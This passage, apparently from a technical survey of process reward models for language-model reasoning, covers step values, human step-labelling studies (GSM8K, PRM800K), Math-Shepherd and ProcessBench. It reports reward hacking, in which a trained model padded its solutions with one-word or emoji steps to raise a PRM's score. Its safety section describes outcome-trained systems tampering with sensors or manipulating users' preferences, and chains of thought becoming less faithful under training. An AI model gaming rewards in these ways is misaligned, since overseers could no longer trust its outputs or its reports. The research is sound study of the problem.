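# Which intermediate reasoning steps a process-based reward should score

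## What a step reward is, and what it can mean for a step to matter

A large language model usually writes out some working before it answers a problem. This text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, which may be a few lines of algebra or many pages with false starts. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods share out credit, reports an average of about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition. To score a trace in parts, researchers cut it into steps, usually lines, sentences or paragraphs. The boundaries between steps are a convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that simple rules such as splitting at blank lines depend on the format a model learned in training, so steps can be inconsistent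 in size.

Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning. The method treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible continuation of the text so far a probability. The policy writes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training then adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as a product of two things:

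Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after text s. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action was. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely next time, and a negative Ψ less likely. Choosing which steps to reward means choosing what to use as Ψ at each point in the trace.

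### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The simplest choice is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer: 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics, a program can often check this. But an outcome reward gives only one number for the whole trace. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. It usually rescales the result, then applies it to every token in the attempt. As *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out, the choice of a lemma in a proof gets the same credit as words that are there only for grammar. If the model makes a blunder and later repairs it, the blunder gets the same credit as the repair.

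Averaging over thousands of attempts partly solves this problem. Mistakes appear more often in wrong solutions than in right ones, so the combined updates tend to make them less likely. Zhang accepts that answer-level credit works reasonably well for single traces, but says it breaks down over long tasks with many rounds of tool use.

Averaging cannot fix a bad route that reliably ends in the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with right answers reach 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, since the reward does not distinguish answers found by derivation from those found by search. Only a controlled training experiment could settle this conjecture.

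A process reward is given to individual steps. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each step of a trace. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the final answer is right. PRM scores have three uses, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews. First, they can be used for best-of-N selection, which samples N finished solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the step scores into one score for the trace, such as their product, minimum, mean or last value. Second, they can guide a search, where the PRM scores partial traces as the policy writes them and the search drops low-scoring branches. Third, they can go into Ψ to train the policy.

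Training demands more of the scorer than selection or search does, because the policy learns whatever raises the score. In selection or search, a mediocre scorer occasionally picks a worse answer but leaves the policy unchanged.

Sources disagree on what the score should measure. Lambert describes the traditional labels as +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one, and warns that they do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates mobile phones, instead gives +1 to a necessary step, 0 to a harmless but useless one and −1 to one that pushes the task off course. A correct but useless step can therefore get +1 under the first scheme and 0 under the second.

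The term PRM is ambiguous in the same way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) takes the model's output to be the probability that a step is correct, and notes in a footnote that other papers use the term differently. One such paper, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), defines a step's quality as the probability that the final answer will be right, given the problem and the steps so far.

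### Value and advantage

That probability has an older name in reinforcement learning, which is value. Write s₀ for the problem alone and sₜ for the problem plus the first t steps. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value V(sₜ) is the probability that the policy, carrying on from sₜ, ends with the right answer. Nobody can read this number off the model, but anyone who can run the model can estimate it. Feed the partial trace back in, sample K completions (rollouts), and take the share that come out right:

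V(sₜ) ≈ (number of right rollouts) / K

The advantage of step t is the value after the step minus the value before it:

Aₜ = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) built a training method on these two formulas. They also found that most steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, have little or no advantage. In one solution they print, a single step supplies the key insight, and the model always finishes correctly after that step.

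The estimates are noisy. With K rollouts, the standard error of an estimated value is √(V(1 − V)/K), where V is the true value. Kazemnejad and colleagues use nine rollouts per step by default, which gives an error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5. They use 256 for their reference measurements, which reduces the error to about 0.03. An advantage is the difference of two such estimates, so nine rollouts will not reliably detect an advantage of 0.15 at a single step. Training can tolerate this because the errors average out over many traces, but a researcher who wants to know whether one particular step mattered needs far more samples.

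### A five-step example

Take the problem of adding up the positive solutions of x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, and suppose a fairly weak model gets it right in 40% of its attempts, so that V(s₀) = 0.40. The model writes this trace:

1. We need the positive numbers x that satisfy the equation, and then their sum.
2. Let u = x². Then u² − 13u + 36 = 0.
3. The discriminant is 169 − 144 = 35, so u = (13 ± √35)/2.
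4. Check: 169 − 144 is 25. So u = (13 ± 5)/2, which is 9 or 4.
5. So x is 3 or 2, and the sum is 5.

The values below are invented for illustration. The last column applies the first-error rule, which marks steps before the first mistake as correct and steps after it as wrong or unscored.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | First-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct restatement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Correct |
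| 2. Useful substitution | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 | Correct |
| 3. Arithmetic slip | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | Wrong |
| 4. Check that catches the slip | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.55 | Wrong or unscored |
| 5. Answer | 0.85 | 1.00 | +0.15 | Wrong or unscored |

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives a reason for the first-error rule's apparent harshness on step 4: steps after an error inherit it, so it is no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. The paper therefore labels the whole trace up to a given point, and once one label is "wrong", all later ones are too. The best-known human step labels follow a similar convention.

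The three methods rank the same five steps differently. The first-error rule ties steps 1 and 2 for first and gives the rest no credit. Ranking by success rate, meaning the value after the step, gives 5, 4, 2, 1, 3. Ranking by advantage gives 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. The check (step 4) ranks first by advantage but gets no credit under the first-error rule. The restatement (step 1) ties for first under that rule and comes fourth under the other two. Step 5 ranks first by success rate mainly because the success rate was already 0.85 before it.

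The advantages add up to +0.60, the final value of 1.00 minus the starting value of 0.40, because the values in between cancel. An outcome reward gives the same total, since this attempt scored 1 and the average attempt scores 0.40. Before rescaling, GRPO gives the full +0.60 to every step, including the slip, while step-level advantages divide it among the steps.

But they do so only at the level of whole steps. If the model had written steps 3 and 4 as one paragraph, the combined advantage would be +0.05, and a bad mistake followed by an excellent check would look like filler. *TPPO* (2026), which tracks value at a few points along each response, similarly cautions that a change in value between two points sums up everything in the interval and does not determine the sign of any single token's contribution.

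The aggregation rule matters just as much. If we treat the five values as PRM scores, the trace gets 1.00 by its last score, 0.67 by the mean, 0.30 by the minimum and about 0.08 by the product. Best-of-N selection might therefore keep or discard this correct solution depending on the rule, even though the step scores are the same.

### Valid, helpful, worth rewarding

Much of the confusion about step rewards comes from treating three questions as one: whether a step is valid, whether it helped this model, and whether rewarding it improves the model.

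Validity concerns a step's text and mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier define it as freedom from error and distinguish it from utility, which is a step's contribution to reaching the right answer. A step can have either without the other. Validity matters even when the answer is right, because people and programs also use the steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a tool-using agent, where one wrong intermediate step can cause damage later. It recommends explicit checks where possible, such as verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of plausibility.

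Whether a step helped depends on which model continues from it. The substitution in step 2 took a weak model from 0.40 to 0.80. A strong model that would have made the substitution anyway might be at 0.99 both before and after, so the step's advantage for that model would be zero, even though the algebra is equally valid in both cases. "Helped" can also refer to a step's necessity, which is how much the answer would change if the step's content were absent. Necessity is a separate quantity from advantage, and measuring it requires a separate experiment.

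Zhang rightly warns against combining such different quantities into one unspecified number called credit. The same survey describes PRMs as fundamentally a way of dividing the final reward, which fits a PRM trained on rollouts much better than one trained on correctness labels. For example, the five-step trace earned the full reward, but the first-error rule gives three of its steps no share.

A step can also matter through the effect its reward has on the policy, which nobody can determine by inspecting the step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on MATH with the usual answer reward plus a PRM's score for every step. Accuracy was lower than with the answer reward alone. The model learned to write many short steps like "understand the pattern", which the PRM scored at up to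 0.98, and later wrote steps of just one word or an emoji. Each extra step with a positive score raised the total reward. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, lists further studies in which trained models padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps.

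One remedy Gao and colleagues propose is to reward the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Training became stable with this change. The total reward stays bounded however long the trace gets, for the same reason that the advantages in the example add up to only +0.60.

Other results are more encouraging about step-level information. Kazemnejad and colleagues still rewarded only the final answer, and changed only how training divides the credit, using advantages estimated from rollouts. Their method beat the standard algorithm, PPO, on both models and both datasets, and reached PPO's best accuracy in one third to two thirds of the time. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a PRM write out a judgment of every step, but used only its final yes or no on the whole solution as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics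 benchmarks, against 43.9% with rewards from known answers. When the PRM judged the steps without writing out its reasons, the average was 44.1%, almost no gain. In the better run, checking the steps helped even though no step was rewarded separately. These results all come from small models on school and competition mathematics, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

A feature of a step can therefore matter little for one of the three questions and a lot for another. For example, the phrasings "Let u = x²" and "treat the square of x as the unknown" are equally valid, but a model that has seen the first far more often may continue better from it. Length doesn't affect whether a step is correct, but it strongly affects training if the reward adds up over steps. The restatement in step 1 is valid but didn't improve the model's chances of success, and a reward that counts correct steps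 would also reward a hundred more like it.

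## Human labels for correct steps: the GSM8K and PRM800K studies

The most direct way to find out whether a step is valid is to ask someone who can do the mathematics. Two studies, one from DeepMind in 2022 and one from OpenAI in 2023, paid people to do this. Later work has borrowed their definitions, which, like their labelling rules, remain more useful than their scores. Both studies' benchmarks are now outdated as measures of what models can do. *SAT* (2026) lists scores of 95.8% on the first study's benchmark and 95.6% on the second's for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Vals AI stopped adding new models to *MATH 500*, a public leaderboard, because scores had saturated.

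### The first major mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it, but people had to check the steps. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The first-error rule then turned this mark into a label for every step.

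The second half of this definition covers more than validity. A true statement is a major mistake if it commits the solution to a dead end, but it is fine if it contributes nothing and does no harm. The labels therefore penalise harmful steps but give no extra credit for progress.

Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them. That left 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The researchers chose only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, because they wanted to spend their annotation budget on difficult cases.

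On these training solutions, annotators agreed 92% of the time about the first incorrect step. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.915. On the solutions used for evaluation, all of which had right answers, annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were correct, so annotators would often have agreed by chance. Uesato and colleagues think that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear slip, while flaws in a solution with a right answer are subtler. Some of the flaws were not mathematical. The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had marked as faulty, and in one the fault was a blank line before the answer.

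### Similar answers, different traces

The study measured final-answer error, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Uesato and colleagues measured them separately because an automatic check can filter out wrong answers but not bad reasoning behind a right answer. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but still gave the right answer, 12.

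The researchers trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome-based training, they prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, trained the model to imitate the ones with right answers, and repeated the cycle. For process-based training, they trained it to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. They then trained some versions further to imitate solutions chosen by a reward model. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by either a plain majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

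| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
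| Outcome reward model's scores only | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome and process supervision gave similar final-answer error, with gaps of one or two percentage points in the first four rows. Trace error differed much more. In the paper's summary, the best model trained only on final answers had a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. However, a model that first learned to imitate human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7%. So the outcome reward did not noticeably damage sound reasoning that the model had already learned from people, but it did not produce such reasoning on its own.

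The size of the gap is uncertain. Each trace-error figure averages two raters' judgments of about 200 solutions. If we count only the errors that both raters marked, 12.4% falls to 2.1% and 3.8% falls to 0.5%, or roughly four solutions and one. If we count every error that either rater marked, the figures are 22.8% and 7.1%, in the same order as before.

The last two rows are the closest the study came to testing a step reward in training. In the PRM version, the policy generated 96 candidates for each next step, the PRM picked one, and the policy was trained to imitate the resulting solution. This did no better than training on whole solutions picked by an outcome reward model.

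### How a reward model learned about steps from answers

One reason for this tie is that the outcome reward model's predictions, surprisingly, agreed more often with human step labels than with the kind of label it was trained on. The model was trained to predict, after every step, whether the final answer was right. On a validation set of 913 steps, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time.

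Timing explains part of this. If a solution first goes wrong in its fifth line, its outcome label is "incorrect" from the first line on. A reward model scoring only the first two lines has no evidence of the later error, so it gives a high score, which matches the step label and contradicts the outcome label. But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. The reward model evidently tended to give such solutions low scores, although they were labeled correct in its training data.

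Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. They warn that this may depend on the subject, since wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. On the olympiad-level problems that Lee and Hockenmaier cite, however, invalid traces with right answers were common, so an outcome label would be a much poorer guide to whether the steps are sound.

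The PRM was also unlikely to differ much from the outcome reward model in this comparison. Because there were so few human labels, the researchers started its training from the finished outcome reward model and adjusted it gently. The tie may reflect a shortage of step labels as much as any weakness in the labels themselves.

### PRM800K and the stop at the first error

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) removed that shortage by collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and releasing them as PRM800K. The problems came from MATH, on which a computer science PhD student scored around 40%, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

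The labellers mostly saw "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best PRM at that point. Each one therefore contained at least one step that the PRM had misjudged, and a label on that step would improve the PRM more than a label on an obvious mistake. The researchers retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds and used it to choose the next batch. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. It also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

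For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons. First, this makes the comparison with outcome labels fair, because both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Second, it adds little work, since a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is correct.

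Neither reason implies that steps after the first error are worthless. In one PRM800K solution, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The third step writes 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is 320,000, and gets a negative label. The next ten steps correctly work out the prime factors of 20!, but the dataset has no labels for them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* justifies the first-error rule by saying that later steps inherit the error, but these ten steps don't use the incorrect factorization.

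The two studies also treat steps after the first mistake differently. Uesato and colleagues label them all incorrect, so their PRM learns to give low scores even to good ones. Lightman and colleagues leave them unlabelled, so their PRM gets no training signal about them, including about mistakes that a trace later corrects.

### What the labels improved

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM by having it choose the best of up to 1,860 generated solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. More solutions give a scorer more good candidates, but also more bad ones that it might score too highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's results got slightly worse as the number of solutions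 rose, while the PRM's did not. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

These two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a cleaner experiment with smaller reward models that all trained on the same solutions. They used the large PRM instead of humans to label the solutions. Step labels up to the first error beat outcome labels at every amount of data, even when the "outcome" label was based on whether the large PRM rated every step correct. That outcome label already accounted for right answers reached by bad reasoning, so the step labels' advantage came from showing where the first mistake was.

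Lightman and colleagues see no real conflict between their results and the earlier GSM8K study. In their experiment too, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and step labelling pulled ahead only when the amounts of both increased. This explanation is plausible, though their study also used harder problems and stronger models.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used the step labels to train only the PRM, and deliberately left reinforcement learning of the generator for later work. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless opens by saying that the company trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The results are good evidence that validity labels help choose among finished solutions, but they don't show what a model would learn to write if those labels became its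 reward.

### Neutral steps

The PRM800K labellers could label a step positive, neutral or negative. According to the paper's appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The main text describes neutral steps less favourably, as ambiguous cases such as a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.

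Labellers had to use a lot of judgment under the written instructions, which call the three options Great, Okay and Bad. A labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a Great step. A step that takes pencil and paper to check is Bad, even if it is true. Repeating an earlier step is Okay, and so is a remark like "Good job!". In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Listing the first few powers of 2 is Great, because it helps the solver understand the problem. Somewhere between the sixth and tenth powers, the labeller should switch to Okay, even though the later lines are just as correct, because by then listing more powers only delays the observation that the last digits repeat.

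A step labeled Great can be one that a smart person might reasonably try, even if it turns out to be the wrong direction. Labelers judge progress by reading the step, without running the model, so their judgment can differ from progress measured by the model's chances of success.

So a label that people often describe as "correct" or "incorrect" also depends on clarity and good sense. The definitions may matter a good deal in practice. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a similar three-way scheme to a language model that labelled reasoning in law, biology and other subjects. The researchers agreed with the model 83% of the time on traces it had marked correct. When they removed the definitions and the known answers from its prompt, agreement fell to 7%. They checked only 30 such traces and removed both at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the definitions.

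The first phase of OpenAI's data collection, which produced about 5% of the data, shows why the neutral label was needed. Labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. For the second phase, the researchers had the model write complete solutions in advance.

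Accepting steps that were correct but made no progress was enough to make solutions stall. This was not reward hacking, because nobody was training the generator at the time.

### Four ways to turn labels into a score

The PRM predicts a probability for each of the three labels, so someone has to decide what to do with the neutral ones. Lightman and colleagues tried counting them as positive and as negative. They also tried two aggregation rules, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest. The results on the 500 test problems were:

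| | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best combination was to multiply the step scores and count neutral steps as positive. A step's score is then the probability that it is acceptable, whether or not it makes progress, and the solution's score is the probability that every step is acceptable. The PRM selected solutions slightly better when its scores did not distinguish useful steps from neutral ones.

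It makes sense not to penalise steps that make no progress when the PRM is choosing among finished solutions. Restating the problem twice doesn't make a correct answer wrong, and marking down the restatements could lead the PRM to rank a shorter but incorrect solution higher. But the evidence is thin. The best and worst scoring rules differ by only four problems out of 500, and penalising these steps does slightly better when a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor. The safest reading is that penalising these steps gave no clear benefit.

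The same choice could matter much more in training, where a policy can add any number of neutral steps. The aggregation rule affects how much reward it gains by doing so. A product of step scores falls with every step that scores below 1, so ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and thirty give 0.55. Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias against long solutions. Adding up positive scores favors long solutions instead, and Gao and colleagues' model learned to pad its solutions under that rule.

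### The safety argument

Both studies also give a reason for scoring steps that doesn't depend on accuracy. They cite *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI-assisted reasoning. The essay argues that a system trained on outcomes will eventually be able to get good evaluations without good results, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If a supervisor instead judges each piece of work by whether it is the right thing to do, the system has no outcome measure to game. This supervision can also work for tasks whose outcomes take too long to observe, such as forecasting over decades.

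Uesato and colleagues give a more specific version. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can earn more by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action when it happened, the assistant could still change their preferences, but the change would not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not favour that action. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that this approach was later named MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

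Lightman and colleagues apply the argument to reasoning traces. A step reward directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. A step reward should also make the reasoning easier to interpret, because the model learns to follow a process that people approve of. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. In this study the PRM also picked better answers, so the tax was negative, which would give developers a commercial reason to adopt the safer method.

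The weak point in using human approval is training a PRM to predict it. People can label only a sample of steps, so the PRM predicts how they would judge the rest. A model can game that prediction, as Gao and colleagues' model did with its one-word steps. People also approve only the written text, which Uesato and colleagues caution need not represent the model's internal reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that rewarding the steps could make the text a less faithful record, though it might also make the reasoning safer. OpenAI's position has shifted, and its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as a private space in which training does not punish the model's thoughts.

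Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far the negative tax would extend beyond mathematics. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that the labels do not transfer easily. When they used a PRM trained on PRM800K to weight the votes of 16 solutions per question, accuracy rose over plain majority voting by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics but by less than 0.4 in law and in philosophy. Further training on step labels from many subjects helped. In another comparison on law, the resulting PRM gained 7.9 points over majority voting, while the mathematical PRM gained 1.3. A language model produced the extra labels, and Zeng and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the traces have correct labels, close to the roughly 80% they cite for PRM800K.

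## Scoring a step by how often it leads to the right answer: Math-Shepherd and the Qwen audit

People labeled the hundreds of thousands of steps in PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with a language model and an answer key. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the value of the partial trace, and uses that value as a label for training a PRM. These labels cost far less than human ones, but they don't measure whether a step is valid.

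### From completions to labels

The procedure has four stages:

1. Sample solutions to problems with known answers, and cut each solution into steps.
2. After each step, give the problem and the steps so far to a completer, a model that finishes the solution N times.
3. Compare the N final answers with the known answer.
4. Label the step. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion got the right answer, and 0 if none did. The soft label is the share of completions that got it.

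A PRM then learns to predict these labels from the text, so it needs no completions when it scores new solutions.

Take the five-step trace from earlier, in which step 3 wrongly computes 169 − 144 as 35 and step 4 catches the slip. With eight completions after each step, the labels might look like this (the counts are invented to fit the earlier values):

| Step | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step valid? |
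|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | Yes |
| 2. Substitution | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Arithmetic slip | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| 4. Check | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| 5. Answer | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |

The hard labels mark all five steps as good, including the slip. The slip has the lowest soft label, but it led to the right answer in only one fewer completion than the valid restatement did.

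Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and scored each solution by its lowest step score. When the PRM chose among 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions per problem, it picked a right answer for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. Using the PRM in reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of every step, raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. But after this training, the PRM was worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved model's MATH solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

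Some later systems leave out the PRM and use the success share as the reward. In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. They sampled four continuations after each of up to six steps and rewarded a trace with the average success share. Accuracy averaged 59.7% over four benchmarks, against 57.6% with a reward for the final answer and 56.3% for the original model. The method needs up to 24 extra continuations per attempt, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is noisy and sensitive to where the trace is split into steps.

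### How the label departs from correctness

A wrong step gets a good label when the completer recovers from it. If the completer succeeds with probability V after a step, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − V)^N

For the slip in the example, V is 0.30. It gets a good label 76% of the time with four completions and 94% of the time with eight, so extra sampling makes this mislabelling more common. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels matched the human ones. Agreement fell with more completions, which they attributed to false positives.

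The opposite error happens when a step is right but the rest of the problem is hard. Suppose a solver correctly reduces an olympiad problem to a lemma that the completer can prove only 5% of the time. All eight completions will fail in 66% of cases, giving the correct step a hard label of 0. More sampling reduces this error, since 64 completions would all fail only 4% of the time, so no choice of N is good for both kinds of error.

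Soft labels don't have this problem with N. They get more accurate as N grows, and in the GSM8K check they moved closer to the human labels. But what they approach is the value, which would be 0.30 for the slip and 0.05 for the correct reduction. Even with unlimited sampling, the wrong step would outrank the right one. (These two steps come from different problems, but a PRM trains on both.)

The label also depends on the completer. In Wang and colleagues' check, larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones. The labels got markedly worse when the researchers removed the problems that the 160 steps came from from the completer's training data, so some of the labels' quality came from training on those problems. A stronger completer should mislabel fewer correct steps on hard problems, but it should also reach the right answer from more incorrect steps.

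The 86% figure comes from grade-school problems, where models rarely reach the right answer through a wrong step. To find out how well the labels work on harder mathematics, researchers needed to test the steps directly.

### ProcessBench: find the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a system can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Missing conditions and justifications count as errors, as do false statements.

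One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The model's solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The correct test answer is therefore "step 3", and later steps don't affect the score.

Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the errors, using reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. About 30% of solutions dropped out during annotation, so the benchmark probably under-represents the cases that are hardest to judge. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators all agreed on the error only 48% of the time.

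The 51.8% figure that Lee and Hockenmaier cite for right answers with invalid traces comes from this benchmark's Omni-MATH solutions. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 32.2% on OlympiadBench.

To test a PRM, the researchers take the first step it scores as incorrect (for some PRMs, the first below a chosen threshold) as its response. The overall score, F1, is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it passes. A PRM that passes everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is 0.

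### Three sources of labels compared

A month after ProcessBench, much the same team published *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an audit of its own attempts to build a PRM. The team had started with Math-Shepherd's method, using about 500,000 problems and eight completions per step, but the resulting model was much worse at finding errors than one trained on the far smaller PRM800K. The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. For one version, a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each solution paragraph by paragraph and stopped at the first error.

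| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. Labels made by judging the text beat labels made by sampling completions by 6.4 points of F1. Human labels did much better still, with less than a third as many solutions. But PRM800K, the human-labeled set, also has different problems and solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

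The breakdown by difficulty fits the two kinds of error described above. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's completion labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On Omni-MATH its F1 was lower (19.8 against 44.3), and it wrongly found an error in 46% of the correct solutions. We would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems had been labeled 0. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem of missing errors. It passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

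Zhang and colleagues' explanation for these results is that completion labels in effect train a value model, which predicts future success, rather than what they call a PRM, which judges the current step.

### Why best-of-N selection hid the difference

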